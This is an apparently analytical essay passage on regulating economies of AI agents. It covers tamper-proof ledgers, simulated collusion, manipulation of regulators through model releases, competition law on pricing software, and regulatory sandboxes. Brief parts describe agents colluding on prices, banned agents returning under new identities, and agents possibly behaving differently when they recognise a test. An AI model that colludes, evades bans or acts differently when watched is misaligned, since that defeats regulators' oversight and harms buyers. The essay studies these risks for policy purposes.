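Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expect AI agents to form an economy that moves too fast for people to supervise. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they propose tamper-proof ledgers that record everything the agents do. Programs would watch the market for fraud and manipulation, other programs could freeze an account while they gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Agents would also carry signed credentials, such as proof of past sales. A regulator could revoke a cheating agent's credentials and shut it out of the market.

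The researchers argue for this design without testing it in a model. The closest test is the market in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues penalised two firms for colluding, using enforcement programs that also kept a permanent log. They never tested the penalties without the log, so their results can't show what the log added, but the experiment is a reasonable place to start checking the premises.

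The game's incentives are realistic for firms that sell the same products, because such firms gain by dividing a market. But Tomašev and colleagues also consider personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation, where one gives way and the other compensates it. That is a bargaining problem, and we can learn little about it from a result about dividing a market. The firms in the experiment also couldn't leave the market. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which Tomašev co-wrote, warns that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive, so safer agents may lose business to careless ones. If owners can choose a market without a ledger, those who plan to cheat have the most reason to go there.

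The penalties did reduce collusion, which is some evidence that agents would respond as forecast. In other experiments, though, agents hardly reacted when the payoffs changed, and sometimes a forecast is wrong even about the direction of the response. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) modelled users, AI developers and regulators as three populations that copy successful behaviour. According to *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), it found that regulation was effective only if users based their trust in developers on how well the regulators did their job. When *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) gave the same three roles to language-model agents, conditional trust seemed to make developers and regulators behave worse, and full trust made them more likely to behave well. Those agents were only playing the parts of firms and officials, so the experiment doesn't establish what real ones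 would do. But the two methods would lead a policymaker to opposite conclusions about whether users should be wary.

A public ledger could also help agents reach a bad equilibrium. In the earlier example, the two sellers earn 18 each per round if both hold back supply and 16 each if both compete. A seller that breaks the cartel earns 20 per round until the other retaliates, and both earn 16 from then on. As before, δ is the probability of another round, and multiplying each total by 1 − δ makes them easier to compare.

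1. If every seller can read the ledger, the other seller retaliates in the next round. Holding back is worthwhile if 18 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 16δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.
2. Suppose that without the ledger, the other seller finds out one round later. The cheat then earns 20 twice. Holding back is worthwhile only if 18 ≥ 20(1 − δ²) + 16δ², which means δ must be at least about 0.71.

At δ = 0.6, the sellers could sustain a cartel with the public ledger but not without it. A ledger that only the regulator can read would prevent this, but agents couldn't use it to refuse to deal with cheats. Tomašev and colleagues discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a statement, such as that it has enough money for a purchase, without revealing anything else. They suggest using these proofs to protect users' privacy, but the proofs might also stop sellers from watching one another.

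Enforcement is a bigger problem. In the experiment, a suspended firm couldn't come back under another name, but in an open market the owner of a banned agent can create a new one. One of the identity systems that Tomašev and colleagues describe is designed for disposable agents and requires no registration. They also suggest requiring proof, such as an iris scan, that a unique person is behind each account. This is meant to stop people claiming shared resources under many names, but it would also make a ban harder to escape.

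Even when agents can be reliably identified, a complete record of what happened doesn't settle who is to blame. The researchers list seven possible causes of harm by an agent, including a fault in the underlying model, a malicious request from the user and an attack by another agent. A regulator that blames the wrong party will fine the wrong party, and in Ostrom's model of a shared meadow, wrongful fines could leave everyone worse off than having no rule.

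Finally, nobody has shown that the rule helps people outside the game, such as buyers. A ledger of everything an agent does could also expose its user's plans, tastes and budget. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this privacy risk, and point out that markets run by agents could ignore the preferences of people who don't have an agent. The simulated firms' payoffs don't account for either harm. The evidence justifies trying penalties in a market with a few sellers, but it doesn't justify a ledger for the whole agent economy.

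### Four uses of a model

Deciding whether to adopt a rule is the most demanding use of a model, but policymakers can also learn things from the model that depend on fewer premises.

A model's result can be a reason to reject a rule. If a rule fails even when the analyst assumes perfect enforcement and agents that understand their incentives, it is unlikely to do better in a real market. The storage charge in the supply-chain competition failed in this way. This reasoning still depends on modeling the situation as the right game, because a public recommendation can be enough to get agents to cooperate in a Stag Hunt but has no effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

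A ranking of several rules is also useful. If simulated agents are 10 points too cooperative under every rule, the order stays the same. Errors that affect one rule more than the others are more serious because they can change the order. Contracts came first in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, but the program enforced every contract perfectly. If a real enforcer made mistakes, the results would worsen more for contracts than for repetition, which needs no enforcer.

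Sometimes a model can replace a doubtful assumption with a threshold that a regulator can check. For example, the condition for fining Ostrom's herders also applies to sellers. In the example with two sellers, colluding brings each seller 2 more per round than competing, so with fines, colluding is less profitable than competing if *F*(*y* − *x*) is above 2. *F* is the fine, *y* is the chance of fining a colluding seller and *x* is the chance of fining a competing one by mistake. If the market's monitors catch 60% of colluding sellers and wrongly fine 10% of competing ones, the fine has to exceed 4. The regulator can test the 60% figure by adding invented cartels to the records and counting how many the monitors find, then adjust the fine.

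*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests another rule with a threshold, a small tax on each transaction to stop agents from flooding a service with requests. Suppose a restaurant booking site charged one cent per search. An agent that searched 300 times an hour would cost its owner $3 an hour, while a person who searched five times would pay five cents. The site would have to find out how much a table is worth to the owner to know whether $3 an hour is enough to deter them.

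A regulator can also use the premises to decide what to monitor after a rule takes effect. For the ledger, it could track how many banned owners return with new agents, how often appeals overturn penalties, how much trade moves to markets without a ledger, and what buyers pay. A change in any of these would show which premise was failing.

### The Poisoned Apple effect

A regulator that updates its rules whenever a new model comes out can be manipulated. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, which first appeared in January 2026, describes how a party could exploit this by releasing a model that nobody ends up using. The researchers call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

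In the main example, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain for them over how to split a sum of money. A regulator chooses among eight sets of rules, which differ in whether agents have full information, whether they can send messages and whether the number of rounds is limited. The regulator's fairness score is 1 for an equal split and falls as the split becomes less equal. The regulator picks the rules with the highest score in equilibrium.

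1. At first, four models are available. The fairest rules allow messages but keep some information private.
2. Alice releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and Bob would lose a fifth of his payoff.
3. To limit the damage, the regulator switches to rules that give agents full information and ban messages.
4. Under the new rules, neither Alice nor Bob wants to use the fifth model. But Alice is better off than before the release, and Bob is worse off.

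| | Alice | Bob | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| **After the release, old rules** | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| **After the release, new rules** | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

The regulator's response is reasonable because, given that the fifth model exists, both Alice and Bob do better under the new rules than under the old ones. Keeping the old rules wouldn't deter Alice, since she would still get 0.51 instead of 0.49.

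To see how common such cases are, the researchers used 80,100 recorded games between 13 models to calculate the effect of more than 50,000 possible releases. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other, and in up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model. After 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best. Releases often improved the outcome when the regulator aimed to maximise efficiency, but often made it worse when the goal was fairness.

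An obvious remedy is to ban the new model, which in this example would restore a fairness score of 1.000. But when the researchers let the regulator ban one model of its choice, the effect became more common. The table shows its share of the cases in which one side gained and the other lost:

| Type of game and regulator's goal | No bans | One ban allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining, fairness** | 25.0% | 40.6% |
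| **Buying and selling, fairness** | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| **Persuasion, efficiency** | 18.3% | 35.7% |

If the regulator can ban only one model and has already done so, it can't ban a new model without allowing the old one again, so the best combination of rules and bans may change. This effect eventually became less common as the number of models the regulator could ban increased.

These figures show that the effect can arise between real language models, but not how often it happens in real markets. The models are all old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the game, the regulator knows every payoff and changes the rules at once. The researchers also calculated the effects of each release but did not examine whether a developer would choose to make it. A company that sells a model worldwide is unlikely to release it just to change the rules of one market, though the release might still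 change them. The regulator's choice can also depend on tiny differences. In the main example, the new rules beat the next best set by only 0.002, and the payoffs are statistical estimates.

The choice of score matters too. In the bargaining game, the fairness score is also 1 if Alice and Bob fail to agree and both get nothing. A regulator that maximised this score alone could end up with rules that prevent deals.

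The main lesson for regulators is that a test of a rule applies only to the models available when it was run. They should repeat the test after major releases and include models that hardly anyone uses. This adds to the problem Lucas described, because which agents are used can change, as well as how they behave.

A regulator could also look for rules that score well across different sets of models. In the example, the old rules score 1.000 without the fifth model and 0.976 with it, while the new rules score 0.990 either way. A regulator that judged rules by their worst score would choose the new rules from the start, and Alice would gain nothing by releasing the fifth model. But nobody uses that model under the new rules, so Alice would presumably get 0.52 and Bob 0.46 even without its release, which would leave Bob no better off than if Alice had manipulated the regulator.

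### What policy bodies and regulators have done

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues drew on game theory to classify the risks from interacting agents. Later that year, three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called for neutral environments for testing how agents from different companies interact. They suggested that bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the network of national AI safety institutes could coordinate this, and proposed a "social contract" of norms for agents. They cite stress tests and an experiment in which groups of language models developed shared conventions, but no game-theoretic model of a rule.

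Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, published by the United Nations University in August 2026, discusses agents in terms of mechanism design, the branch of game theory concerned with choosing rules. Marwala wants African governments to require a stress test before any automated market goes live on a national or continental scale. The essay doesn't specify which game or simulation the test should use.

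British regulators have mainly explained how existing law applies. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. On 30 October, it covered personal agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). On 16 November, it wrote to ministers about what it expects from companies that launch these agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes the forum's complaint in that letter that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

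The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its own expectations a week later in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) says in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or invest at speed and scale. Some of these products may need authorisation before launch, and others may need it as they develop.

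Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) said in a statement on 24 November that it had spent several weeks discussing the launch of the Muse agent with Meta, which had made its terms fairer as a result. The regulator will continue to review how Muse works in practice, and users can report problems with agents through an online form. The statement doesn't cite any game models or simulations. It focuses on what a supplier owes its own customers, so it doesn't cover what happens when thousands of agents compete for the same restaurant tables. Users might not report that problem either, because each agent would be doing what its user asked.

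The French Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* includes an experiment on how two AI agents recommend products and refer to their sources, but the experiment did not examine how agents respond to one another. The opinion also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. If agents met at random in those proportions, both would come from these three companies in about 71% of encounters. A regulator could therefore cover most encounters by testing the three companies' agents together, though SIPRI pointed out in 2025 that no framework required or enabled companies to do this.

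#### Laws on pricing software

Competition authorities have done more about pricing software than about agents in general, but courts ask different questions from game theorists. In July 2026, a US federal appeals court revived a lawsuit by guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City, deciding only that the case could continue. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports the allegations that competing hotels gave private data on prices and occupancy to the same software platform, knew that their rivals were doing so, and usually followed the prices it recommended. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that they allegedly followed them about 90% of the time.

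The US Justice Department gives companies similar advice. In September, Daniel Glad, a department official, told them to "know what data go in, where the outputs go", and whether competitors' private information influences their prices. In a criminal case, prosecutors must also prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt, as Morrison Foerster explains.

These tests suit competitors that share a pricing service. They are less suited to the algorithms in the collusion experiments, which raised prices without any agreement or private data. Game models are thus most useful to competition authorities where the law is weakest, because they can show that a market is at risk of high prices even if there is no agreement.

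Some newer measures may not depend on finding an agreement. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), written with AI assistance, reports that the European Commission adopted guidelines on 3 September under which shared pricing algorithms can support a finding of collective dominance. The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reports that Maryland had a ban on some algorithmic pricing in force by October and that 24 states were considering further laws. New York City's proposed Power Act would let private parties sue over unfair business practices. Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits* warns that this would expose companies that use pricing software to more lawsuits, but the act may not pass.

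### Sandboxes, staged release and monitoring

A policymaker who isn't ready to rely on a model can try a rule on a small scale first. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) recommends doing this in simulated economies, where a government could introduce a tax or a market rule and look for side effects. Simulations don't harm anyone, but they depend on the same assumptions as other models.

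Tomašev and colleagues consider theory alone "insufficient" for proposals as new as theirs. They want regulators, companies and researchers to run supervised pilots, known as regulatory sandboxes, in which real agents do real work. The agents might manage a university's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. A pilot can test what modelers have to assume, such as whether the enforcer identifies the right culprit and whether people outside the market suffer.

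The researchers use "permeability" to mean how much the agents' economy and the outside world can affect each other. Low permeability limits the damage if something goes wrong. For example, agents could trade in their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, and agents might behave differently if they recognised it as a test. The pilot can therefore start with low permeability and increase it gradually. A booking platform could similarly introduce a deposit in one city, compare the number of empty tables with that in a similar city, and then extend the rule.

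Pilots are less good at finding rare problems. If a rule goes badly wrong once in 10,000 trades, a pilot with 1,000 trades has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A market with a million trades a day would have about 100 such failures in that time. Pilots can also miss problems that appear only in large groups, and their results can go out of date when developers release new models. Marwala makes the related argument that systems need continuous auditing and monitoring because they can perform perfectly in testing and then find unexpected strategies once in use.

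Monitoring, however, finds a problem only after it has begun, which may be too late in a fast market. In the flash crash of 2010, interacting trading programs helped cause a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion, according to SIPRI. No human reviewer could have worked through the evidence in that time. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting software freeze accounts and transactions automatically. That is fast enough, but it will sometimes stop legitimate trades, and the regulator needs to know how often.

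A pilot can help answer that question before the market opens. If the pilot's automatic system wrongly froze 2% of honest accounts, the regulator could estimate the harm to users and treat a later rise to 6% as a warning. Marwala wants a stress test before launch and a named regulator with the power to withdraw the system afterwards. That power is easiest to use early. The SIPRI essay argues that adding safeguards to a technology after many people have adopted it is often expensive and difficult. A regulator should therefore decide before each expansion which results would make it stop.
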